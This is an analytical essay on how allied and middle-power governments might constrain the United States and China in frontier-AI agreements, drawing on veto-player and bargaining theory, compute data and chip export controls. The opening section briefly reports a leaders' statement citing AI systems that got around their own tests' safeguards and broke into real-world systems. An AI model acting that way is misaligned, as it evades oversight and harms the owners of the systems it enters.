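# How allied and middle-power governments constrain the United States and China in multilateral AI agreements

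## Who negotiates over frontier AI, who depends on it, and what counts as a constraint

Multilateral AI agreements are commitments among three or more governments about how companies and states build, test and use artificial intelligence. Most existing agreements are voluntary. The most contested concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these systems, which makes those two states the leading powers in any negotiation. Other governments have little frontier AI of their own, but their firms and citizens use it and would share in the damage if it went wrong. It is disputed whether these governments, acting together, can change what the United States and China sign, refuse or ignore.

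A general-purpose AI system can write software, answer medical questions and carry out a series of actions on a computer, whereas an older system might only have read X-rays. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary. Governments worry about frontier systems because a model that can help a program's owner find flaws in it can also help an attacker find them. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement launched by Finland and Norway, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union pointed to recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards of their own tests and broke into real-world systems.

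### Why two countries lead

Developers train frontier models by running text and other data through specialised chips. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) over more than a hundred days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Few organisations can pay for the chips, the electricity and the engineers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

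American policy accounts for part of China's deficit. Washington restricts which advanced chips Chinese companies may buy but licenses some sales, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Trump administration uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean AI.

Notable AI models are spread more evenly across countries than chips are. Stanford HAI lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. A model can also be notable without being at the frontier, so South Korea's five do not make it a third leading power. China's claim to second place rests on the quality of its models as well as their number. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that the best American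 model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. It is uncertain whether Chinese developers can stay that close with about a seventh of the American computing power.

### What it means to depend on frontier AI

A middle power is a state that cannot match the leading powers in AI but has diplomatic, economic or technical influence. Canada, Germany, India and South Korea are examples. A dependent state is one whose firms, public services or citizens rely on frontier AI from foreign companies. Most middle powers are also dependent states, as are many poorer countries that lack comparable influence in negotiations.

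How developers release their models largely determines how deep the dependence goes. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off that access at any moment, and its government can order it to do so. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. A customer abroad can then run a private copy that nobody else can switch off. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. A state that loses access to the best model loses little if the premium is small, but has a serious problem if it is large.

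In June 2026, Winter-Levy recounts, the US government told the American developer Anthropic to end all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The company switched both models off for every user. It believed that officials had learned of a way around one of the safeguards, and objected that this was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", as LBC reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*. Some early testers, among them the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after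 US order*. ENISA was not exempted even though most EU members are military allies of the United States. The US government later lifted the restrictions.

States can depend on Chinese suppliers in the same way, but those suppliers have far fewer sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue understates their reach, since several Chinese developers publish model weights that anyone can use for free.

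### Allies, partners and states that deal with both

An ally is a state with a formal defence commitment to or from a leading power. The United States has dozens of allies: Canada and the European members of NATO, and Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines in the Pacific. China has one mutual-defence treaty, signed with North Korea in 1961. The phrase "allied governments" therefore refers almost entirely to American allies, which are a large and rich group.

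The states that work closely with Beijing on AI are better called partners than allies, because their ties rest on trade, finance and technology. China conducts much of its AI diplomacy through BRICS, a club of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Asian security grouping (The Next Web, 2026). It also offers developing countries help with technology and training. A partner that crosses Beijing risks losing a loan or a data centre, while an American ally that crosses Washington may also have to think about who would defend it, so the two powers have different kinds of leverage.

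Many governments deal with both the United States and China. India belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and has stayed out of China's rival organisation, yet it hosted the 2026 BRICS summit in Delhi. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, argues that competition between the two powers for markets gives countries in this position some leverage. That competition may also give them a reason to avoid commitments. India did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian statement at its launch. Alliance status is a poor guide to which governments will speak up, since Japan, South Korea and Britain, all American allies, did not sign at the launch either, while Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore did.

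### Where the talks happen

Six settings matter for what follows.

- In the Super Intelligence Dialogue, the subject of Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Washington and Beijing discuss AI risks with no third government in the room.
- The G20 brings the largest economies together, and in September 2026 all its members endorsed non-binding, US-proposed guidelines on AI, the Carolina Principles, which go to their leaders in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.
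- The United Nations holds a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began in Geneva in 2026 over American opposition, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes.
- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, where 88 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration built on voluntary measures, as Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) records.
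- Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a group of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI.
- The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, is a group of 29 countries that aims to align rules and technical standards, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*.

A seat gives a government more influence in some of these settings than in others. The G20 adopts its texts by consensus, so any member can in principle block one. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to all states, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that it cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. Other states have no seat in the bilateral dialogue and can influence it only through Washington or Beijing.

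### What counts as a constraint

Other states constrain the United States, China, or both when they cause an agreement to differ from what those powers would otherwise have shaped. A constraint can take four forms, each of which leaves evidence that an outsider can look for.

Other states may block an agreement. The evidence of a block is that a leading power supported a draft, a state whose consent was required refused it, and the draft was not adopted.

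Allied and middle-power governments may force an amendment. Comparing drafts provides evidence of this when the final text includes a clause that the leading power had resisted or omits one that it had wanted.

Delay is the easiest effect to overlook, because the agreement is eventually signed and looks like a success for its sponsors. But AI developers replace their models within months, so an agreement that comes a year late may cover systems that hardly anyone still uses.

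Finally, other states may get the United States or China to sign an agreement it would otherwise have refused, by making refusal more damaging or participation more attractive.

A constraint need not be good for safety. Allies constrain the United States and China when they wreck a sound agreement between the two, and also when they draw one of them into a treaty.

Persuasion differs from constraint because it changes what the leading power wants. If a Norwegian prime minister convinced an American president that frontier models were dangerous, the president would now want a treaty, and nobody would have constrained him. A constrained power keeps its original preference but settles for something else because other states have changed what it stands to gain or lose. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since governments that give way under pressure often say they were convinced. Signs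 of pressure include a government demanding something in return or trying to leave the agreement once the pressure eases.

Statements that change nothing are not constraints either, however many leaders sign them. The Finnish and Norwegian statement calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and requires no one to test anything. It could become the basis of a constraint if its signatories later acted on it, for instance by making access to their markets conditional on such tests.

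The G20 provides a clearer example from outside AI. At Johannesburg in November 2025, it adopted a declaration with language on climate change that the United States had long opposed. The United States had boycotted the meeting, and the other members drafted the text without it. A White House official called the process "shameful", according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. The other members showed that they could issue a text without the United States, but they did not get it to join, nor did they change anything it was about to sign.

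### Why the cause is hard to establish

A leading power that signs a text other states have asked for may have yielded to them or may have wanted the same thing from the start, and the signature alone does not show which. The best evidence is a record of what the power wanted before the talks began. Such a record exists for the Carolina Principles. On 1 September 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The members then endorsed principles that advise against such bodies. The United States got what it wanted on that point, so the unanimous endorsement, even though it included China, is not evidence that anyone changed the US position.

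The order of events can also mislead. In September 2026, the leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian statement insisted that AI remain under human control. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose account VOA reported. This sequence doesn't show that the smaller states influenced the agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so both capitals had their own reasons to agree well before the statement appeared. The new understanding is also missing from every written statement released after the talks, so outsiders cannot compare drafts to see whether a third government influenced it.

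Several pressures often push toward the same outcome. When Washington restored foreign access to Anthropic's models, allied governments had reason to want this, but so did Anthropic, which had publicly contested the order restricting access and was preparing to sell shares. The reversal alone does not show who caused it. The United States and China also constrain each other. If the United States drops a clause because China objects, the text changes without any constraint from a middle power.

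If the United States and China signed the same AI agreement, the US signature would be stronger evidence of outside pressure. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so such pressure would be a plausible part of the explanation if his government accepted a binding international regime. Chinese officials already profess support for a leading UN role in AI governance, so China's signature on a general UN text would reveal little. A better test would be whether China accepted a real burden, such as independent testing of its models by foreign evaluators.

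The opposite error is to miss constraints that leave no trace in published records. A government that expects its allies to refuse a proposal may never put it forward. The allies have then narrowed what it can do, but there is no draft, refusal or delay to find. Only officials' later accounts or leaked negotiating papers are likely to reveal these constraints.

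## How a third government can narrow what two powers can agree

Two theories from political science help predict when an ally's refusal, or the expectation of one, would matter. One concerns veto players, actors who must consent before the status quo can change. The other concerns negotiators who bargain with foreigners while answering to people at home. Scholars developed both by studying parliaments, presidents and trade talks, but the reasoning also applies to an ally whose consent Washington or Beijing needs.

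### Veto players and the room for change

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used veto players to compare how easily countries can change their policies. A veto player may be one person, such as a president, or a body that votes, such as a chamber of parliament. Tsebelis argued that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as the members of each voting body think more alike. A divided chamber can often produce a majority for a change that a united one would reject.

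Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, measures the room for change by the size of the win-set, the set of agreements that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. If the win-set is empty, nothing changes, even if some players are unhappy with the status quo. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, pairs the win-set with the unanimity core, the set of policies that the veto players would never all agree to replace. Adding a veto player can shrink the win-set and enlarge the core, or leave both unchanged, but it never makes change easier.

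A newcomer makes no difference if its position lies between those of the existing veto players. Such a player, which Tsebelis calls "absorbed", never objects to a change the others all want. To see why, suppose that the existing players all prefer some change to the status quo and the newcomer does not. A line halfway between the change and the status quo would then separate the existing players, who are all nearer to the change, from the newcomer. The newcomer's position therefore could not lie between theirs.

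Voting rules determine whether one ally's objection can block a decision. Every member of a group has a veto under unanimity, but only the group as a whole has one under majority rule. European governments decided by unanimity in practice until the Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting. Tsebelis recounts that they then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. The governments that changed the rule also wanted the single market, so the rule alone does not explain the results.

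### An example with one issue

A small example shows which allies can use a veto. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how strict governments want AI limits to be. Let x be the strictness of international limits on frontier AI, with the existing situation at 0. Each state has an ideal point p, the strictness it would choose if it decided alone, and prefers outcomes nearer to p. It therefore prefers an agreement at x to the existing situation when x lies between 0 and 2p. A state with an ideal point of 0.3 accepts anything up to 0.6.

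Suppose the United States prefers 0.3 and China prefers 0.4. The United States would accept anything from 0 to 0.6 and China anything from 0 to 0.8, so both would accept 0 to 0.6. They would probably settle between 0.3 and 0.4, because both would gain by moving towards that range from any point outside it. Now suppose a third government must also consent.

| States that must consent | Agreements they all accept |
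|---|---|
| United States (0.3) and China (0.4) | 0 to 0.6 |
| The same two and a state at 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 |
| The same two and a state at 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| The same two and a state at 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |

The state at 0.8 wants much stricter limits than either leading power, but its veto does not change what they can agree on, because it accepts anything up to 1.6. A deal at 0.35 is weaker than it wants, but refusing would leave it with 0, which is worse.

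The state at 0.1 accepts nothing above 0.2. Both leading powers would like stricter limits, but they have to choose between 0.2 and no agreement. A state at 0.2 lowers the top of the win-set only to 0.4. The two powers would have settled between 0.3 and 0.4 anyway, so its veto may have no effect on the final text.

A veto therefore helps states that want weaker limits, because an agreement can be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept. States that want stricter limits need other leverage, such as something to offer or withhold. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement, for example, would gain little if they could only veto a US-China agreement.

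The result reverses once strict limits exist. Suppose a treaty already sets strictness at 0.7 and the two powers want to loosen it. Both would accept any new level from 0.1 to 0.7. The state at 0.8 accepts only levels from 0.7 to 0.9, so it can veto every reduction, even though its veto could not help it obtain a treaty. This is why the state at 0.8 is not absorbed in Tsebelis's sense. A state at 0.35 would be, since it lies between the two powers and would never refuse what both wanted, wherever the talks began. Governments that want strict limits thus have a good reason to insist that any treaty require unanimity for later amendments.

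### Allies at a second table

The example treats each state as a single person. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader who sits at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision process, formal or informal, that a government needs in order to carry out a deal. A vote of the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds, is a formal example. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. If a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failure to ratify, even without a vote.

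In this scheme, allies are another group whose approval a negotiator may need. European Union trade negotiators already work under this kind of constraint. In *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) describe them as playing "a three, not a two level game", because they bargain with Washington and then answer to member governments, which answer to their own voters. An American negotiator who needed European and Japanese consent for an AI deal with Beijing would be in a similar position. But unlike EU governments, which vote on the union's trade agreements, American allies have no legal vote on what Washington signs with Beijing.

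Putnam also explains why the same ally may be stubborn one year and flexible the next. Those who ratify an agreement compare it with having no agreement, and the less they would suffer without one, the fewer deals they accept. He expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they make. Small, open economies are more likely to support international agreements, and many of the states that depend on foreign AI have such economies.

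The lack of an AI agreement may become more harmful during the talks, because companies keep releasing stronger models. Suppose existing safeguards would erode without a deal, moving the no-agreement outcome from 0 to −0.2. A state with an ideal point of 0.1 would then accept anything up to 0.4, twice its previous limit of 0.2, including a deal at 0.35 that it would have refused before. Its limit rises only if it believes the danger is real and expects to be exposed to it.

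A leader who needs other people's approval may also make a promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. During the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. Allies could cause the same problem in AI if Washington promised Beijing that foreign suppliers would follow an agreed limit and the suppliers' governments then refused. Chinese negotiators who foresaw this might offer less or ask to see allied commitments first.

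### When tied hands help a negotiator

An ally's refusal can be useful to the power that has to respect it. Each side in a negotiation tries to hide how much it would concede, but the economist Thomas Schelling saw in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator who really cannot concede has no need to bluff. In a passage that Putnam quotes, he wrote that negotiating power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions", because the other side must then come closer or go without a deal. Later scholars called this the Schelling conjecture. The US Secretary of State used it during the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, when he repeatedly told the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

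The example above shows how an ally could have the same effect as the Senate. Without an ally involved, the United States (0.3) and China (0.4) might split the difference at 0.35. If an American ally with an ideal point of 0.15 has a veto, it will accept nothing above 0.3, so the strictest possible deal is the United States' ideal point. The veto constrains China to the United States' benefit. With an ally at 0.1, the ceiling drops to 0.2, and both powers do worse than at 0.35. An ally is therefore most useful to its protector when it is somewhat more reluctant than the protector, and harmful when it is much more reluctant.

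Schelling warned that fixed positions can cause a breakdown, and Putnam illustrates the danger with two parties dividing a fixed gain. If one of them tightens its ratification rule a little, the remaining deals all favour it, but if it tightens the rule further, no deal remains that both can ratify.

The evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from trade. Duchesne, whose work Clark and colleagues report, examined cases from 1975 to 1993 in which the United States used Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. American negotiators had less success against governments that faced more institutional constraints at home. They did much better against Japan, where a majority government faces no institutional veto in parliament, than against the EU with its many member governments. But Japan was also about four times as exposed to an interruption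 of trade as the United States, after adjusting for the size of the two economies, while the EU and the United States were about equally exposed. Clark and colleagues accept that this equal exposure explains part of Europe's success, so the comparison with Japan cannot separate the effect of vetoes from the effect of exposure.

In 1987 the United States proposed to end all farm subsidies by 2000. France wanted to keep the European system of export subsidies and could veto any common position. The European side could therefore offer only what France would accept, which was too little for Washington. Attempts to conclude the talks failed in December 1990 and December 1991. In November 1992 European negotiators, who by then had more freedom from their governments, reached a compromise, the Blair House agreement, despite strong French opposition. France fought to get its veto back and largely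 succeeded in 1993. The United States then reopened the agreement and made concessions that favoured European farmers, especially the French.

A single government thus changed terms that two larger parties had already settled. Washington was under pressure from a deadline as well as from the French veto. American negotiators wanted to finish by 15 December 1993, when the president's authority to put a trade deal to Congress for a vote without amendments ran out. The veto had also contributed to years of deadlock before the compromise.

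Formal models differ on how often a negotiator gains from being constrained at home. In Milner and Rosendorff's model, which Clark and colleagues review, the negotiator is unsure what the legislature at home will accept, and the constraint helps only under quite limited conditions. Clark and Duchesne assumed instead that the foreign side is unsure what the legislature will accept, so the negotiator can bluff, and they found that the constraint helps in more cases. An American negotiator might find it harder to bluff about allies than about Congress, since Chinese diplomats can ask Berlin or Seoul directly.

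Domestic constraints may bind both sides in a negotiation. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) analyses this case, which earlier models generally left out. Forward-looking voters may value a hawkish leader as a tough bargainer, but *In the shadow of elections* (2023) argues that this reputation can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks even agree to worse deals than doves would.

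Most of these models let the ratifier only accept the deal or end the talks. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys lets the talks continue after a refusal. Two negotiators take turns making offers, the ratifier has to approve any deal, and all three lose from delay. All three also prefer every possible deal to the existing situation, so in earlier models the ratifier would have had no influence. Here it can turn down an acceptable offer and wait for a better one. Humphreys finds that the ratifier then usually helps the negotiator whose offers it prefers.

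This qualifies the conclusion about states that want strict limits. The state at 0.8 prefers China's position of 0.4 to the American position of 0.3. If it were patient enough, it could move the deal from about 0.35 towards 0.4 by continuing to refuse. It could get no further this way, because neither leading power would offer more than 0.4. A government that wants strict limits because it fears an early disaster would also find it hard to wait.

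A third player that must ratify a deal has this influence only if it has a stake in the outcome. In another of Humphreys's examples, two negotiators split a dollar, and the third player receives a small part of the second negotiator's share. If the third player is more patient than the second negotiator, the result is the same as if it had taken over the bargaining. If it receives nothing from either offer, it has no reason to block a deal. Humphreys also shows that the need for ratification can leave both negotiators worse off. In one case, their payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to about 8.3 and 9.7 because one of them wins over the third player with a concession on an issue that matters a great deal to the other.

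A state that wants strict limits could also limit its own freedom to compromise. Suppose the parliament of the state at 0.8 forbids its government to sign anything below 0.5. If the other two need its signature, only deals from 0.5 to 0.6 remain, and the United States would still prefer 0.5 to no deal. If the parliament set the minimum at 0.7, no deal would be possible, and the state would be left with 0, the outcome it likes least. The United States and China might also doubt that the parliament would keep to its law once a real agreement was available.

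### Adding access to AI as a second issue

Governments rarely negotiate about strictness alone. Many also want their own firms and agencies to have access to the best models, especially since the Anthropic cut-off of June 2026. A second number can represent an ally's access to frontier AI, from 0 for none to 1 for full access. The existing situation is then (0, 0.6), meaning no international limits and fairly good access. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrative.

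The ally's ideal point is (0.5, 1.0), so it wants moderately strict limits and full access. It judges any outcome by its straight-line distance from that point. The existing situation is 0.5 away in strictness and 0.4 away in access, so its distance is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or about 0.64. The ally accepts any deal that is closer than this.

| Outcome | Strictness | Access | Distance from the ally's ideal | Ally's answer |
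|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing situation | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | |
| Deal that cuts access | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.81 | Refuses |
| Deal that keeps access | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.43 | Accepts |

If this ally had judged the deal only on strictness, it would have accepted anything up to 1.0, and its veto would have had no effect. Because it also cares about access, it refuses a deal whose safety terms it likes. A leading power that wanted limits on AI could therefore face resistance from the governments that most favour such limits, if the same agreement cut them off from the models.

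The refusal need not end the talks. Suppose both leading powers would like to reduce allied access to 0.2, perhaps to keep dangerous models away from hackers. Their ideal points are (0.3, 0.2) for the United States and (0.4, 0.2) for China. The deal that keeps access at 0.6 is 0.40 from each ideal point. Having no deal is farther from both, at 0.50 for the United States and 0.57 for China, so they would rather amend the text than lose it. They might not have to keep access at 0.6, because at a strictness of 0.35 the ally would accept access as low as about 0.38. The new limits make up for part of the ally's loss.

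The distances above weight strictness and access equally, but the outcome depends on how much the ally cares about each. If the ally gave squared gaps in access less than about 0.47 times the weight of squared gaps in strictness, it would accept even the deal that cuts its access to 0.2. Leading powers therefore have reason to find out whether each ally mainly wants safety or the technology.

Putnam shows that bargaining over several issues makes package deals possible. His main case is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to spend an extra 1 per cent of its national product to stimulate growth. Japan promised to try for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices, a step Congress had blocked. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary in each country but worked only because a strong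 minority inside each government already wanted the policy. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, for example, "let himself be pushed" into spending that he privately favoured.

An ally that wanted strict AI limits could look for a minority in Washington or Beijing that also wanted them, and offer something to win over that minority's opponents. It might give up some access, or promise to buy certain products, in return for stricter testing. Such an offer would give the ally leverage that a veto alone does not. The Bonn case suggests that outside pressure will not be enough if nobody inside the leading power wants the limits.

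### Formal and practical vetoes

The calculations assume that each government acts as one, knows roughly what the others want, and dislikes deviations from its ideal point equally in either direction. Putnam would question the first assumption, since officials in the same government often disagree about the national interest. The most important assumption is that the agreement cannot go ahead without the third government. If the United States and China can sign and carry out a deal by themselves, the ally's ideal point has no effect on the win-set.

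*Voting and vetoing* (Winter 1996) models a committee in which some members have a veto and others do not. In every equilibrium, meaning every outcome from which no member would gain by acting differently, the members without a veto receive none of the benefits. A state without a veto therefore cannot count on a share of the gains, although real governments sometimes share them for other reasons, such as friendship or a wish for legitimacy.

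A veto can be formal or practical. A state has a formal veto when a forum's rules require its agreement, as the G20's do. That veto applies only to what the forum itself adopts. If Brazil blocked an AI declaration in the G20, the United States and China could still make the same commitments in a bilateral agreement.

Governments have long avoided formal vetoes by changing the procedure. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that the French parliament's right-wing majority wanted, the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Tsebelis uses this case to show that changing the procedure can reduce the number of veto players. Other states can also disregard a veto, as the other G20 members did at Johannesburg.

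A state has a practical veto when it controls something the agreement needs to work. Putnam's unions had no formal vote, but they had a practical veto because the spending cuts needed their cooperation. In AI, a plan to track advanced chips might need help from the countries that make parts of them or host large data centres. The next section examines which of these inputs are real chokepoints. Since moving the talks to another forum does not remove such a veto, the leading powers have to find a substitute for what the holdout controls, redesign the agreement so it no longer needs the holdout, or change the holdout's mind.

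A practical veto is usually a matter of degree. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's AI chips refuses to take part, the agreement can still cover the other 95 per cent. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power, so they could limit most large training projects without anyone else's help. They would be less able to act alone if the agreement required them to monitor chips along the whole supply chain. The strength of a state's practical veto therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to do, and the two powers can take this into account when they design it.

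A government with a veto may also choose not to use it. Ganghof (2003), in a review of veto-player theories, notes that they assume an actor with the power to block will use it to further its own interests. An ally's interests extend beyond AI, so a government that depends on American troops may accept an AI agreement it dislikes rather than risk a quarrel over its defence. Judged only by its response to the AI text, it would look like a state that had no objection. Several smaller states may also be able to block an agreement only if they refuse together, and the leading powers can then try to win them over one at a time.

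## What other states can withhold, and what can be withheld from them

A state that controls something an AI agreement needs has a practical veto, but using it may hurt that state more than it hurts Washington or Beijing. The most useful thing to control is a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers sell and that buyers cannot replace quickly. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea each have one in the production of AI chips. All four rely on the United States for frontier AI and for help with their defence, and Washington can withhold either.

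### Who loses less from a rupture

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives leverage to whichever country would lose less if the trade ended. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Either government could have stopped the trade, but doing so would have ruined many Bulgarian producers and hardly affected the German economy, so only Germany could make a convincing threat.

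The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the idea now known as asymmetric interdependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguished sensitivity, the damage a country suffers before it can adjust, from vulnerability, the damage that remains after it has adjusted. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise. If only one of them can switch to domestic wells at a moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable and has less leverage in a long dispute.

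A threat to withhold supplies is believable only if the state making it values its demand more than its own loss from carrying it out, even if the other side would lose more. Suppose the Netherlands demanded mandatory tests of frontier models and threatened to stop supplying chipmaking machines. In arbitrary units, the United States would lose 20 from the stoppage and 5 from accepting the tests, while the Netherlands would lose 10 from the stoppage. The United States would rather accept the tests than lose the machines. But if the tests are worth only 4 to the Netherlands, it would not accept a loss of 10 to get them, so the United States can ignore the threat. American retaliation would increase the Dutch loss further. The threat would become believable if other governments shared enough of that loss.

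### Chipmaking machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. It also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the market for the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and then develop the pattern.

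Dutch export controls directly restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chinese chipmakers instead use DUV machines and expose each wafer several times. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese plants, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses them to make Huawei's AI processors. Only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

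A ban on sales of new DUV machines would hurt China slowly. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports. Ending maintenance would hurt sooner, because the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. That is still slow for talks about AI, since developers may replace a model more than once in that time.

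ASML's machines also give the Netherlands potential leverage over the United States. The company's customers include Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, which make chips for American companies. If deliveries stopped, these manufacturers could keep using the machines they have but would find it hard to expand. The Hague and Washington have quarreled publicly about sales to China, not about any threat to stop these deliveries.

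Giving up sales to China would be expensive for ASML. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, and China provided 19 per cent of the company's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. Beijing has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. Refusing to supply TSMC and Samsung would probably cost ASML even more, because it sells almost nothing in Europe.

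Using this leverage also weakens it. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up this growth. He has an interest in saying so, but buyers who fear losing a supplier do have a reason to pay for a substitute, even a worse one.

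### Whether Washington needed Dutch and Japanese consent

The export controls on these machines are the best available test of whether the United States needs its allies' agreement to carry out a policy on AI hardware, and the results have changed over time.

In 2019 ASML was about to ship its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale by itself, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion article. Washington needed Dutch consent, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. American officials shared an intelligence assessment, the Dutch licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

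In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of American chipmaking tools to China's advanced plants. Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell theirs, so Washington spent months persuading both governments to follow. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced DUV machines that September.

A month later Washington acted alone and restricted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian article based on Reuters, describes what followed. Dutch members of parliament asked their government what this meant for the country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled to obtain licences in both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained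 the licensing of both models by adopting the American wording in its own rules, and so accepted a policy it had not been asked to approve. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision "for our security".

In December 2024, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule, which claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, to more chip equipment. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The exemption suggests that American officials still saw some value in allied cooperation, even where they believed they could do without it.

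Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to limit such exemptions. It would require allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools for China. The Senate version would give them 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on foreign suppliers. The House version would allow 240 days and forbid officials from accepting allied rules that are weaker in practice.

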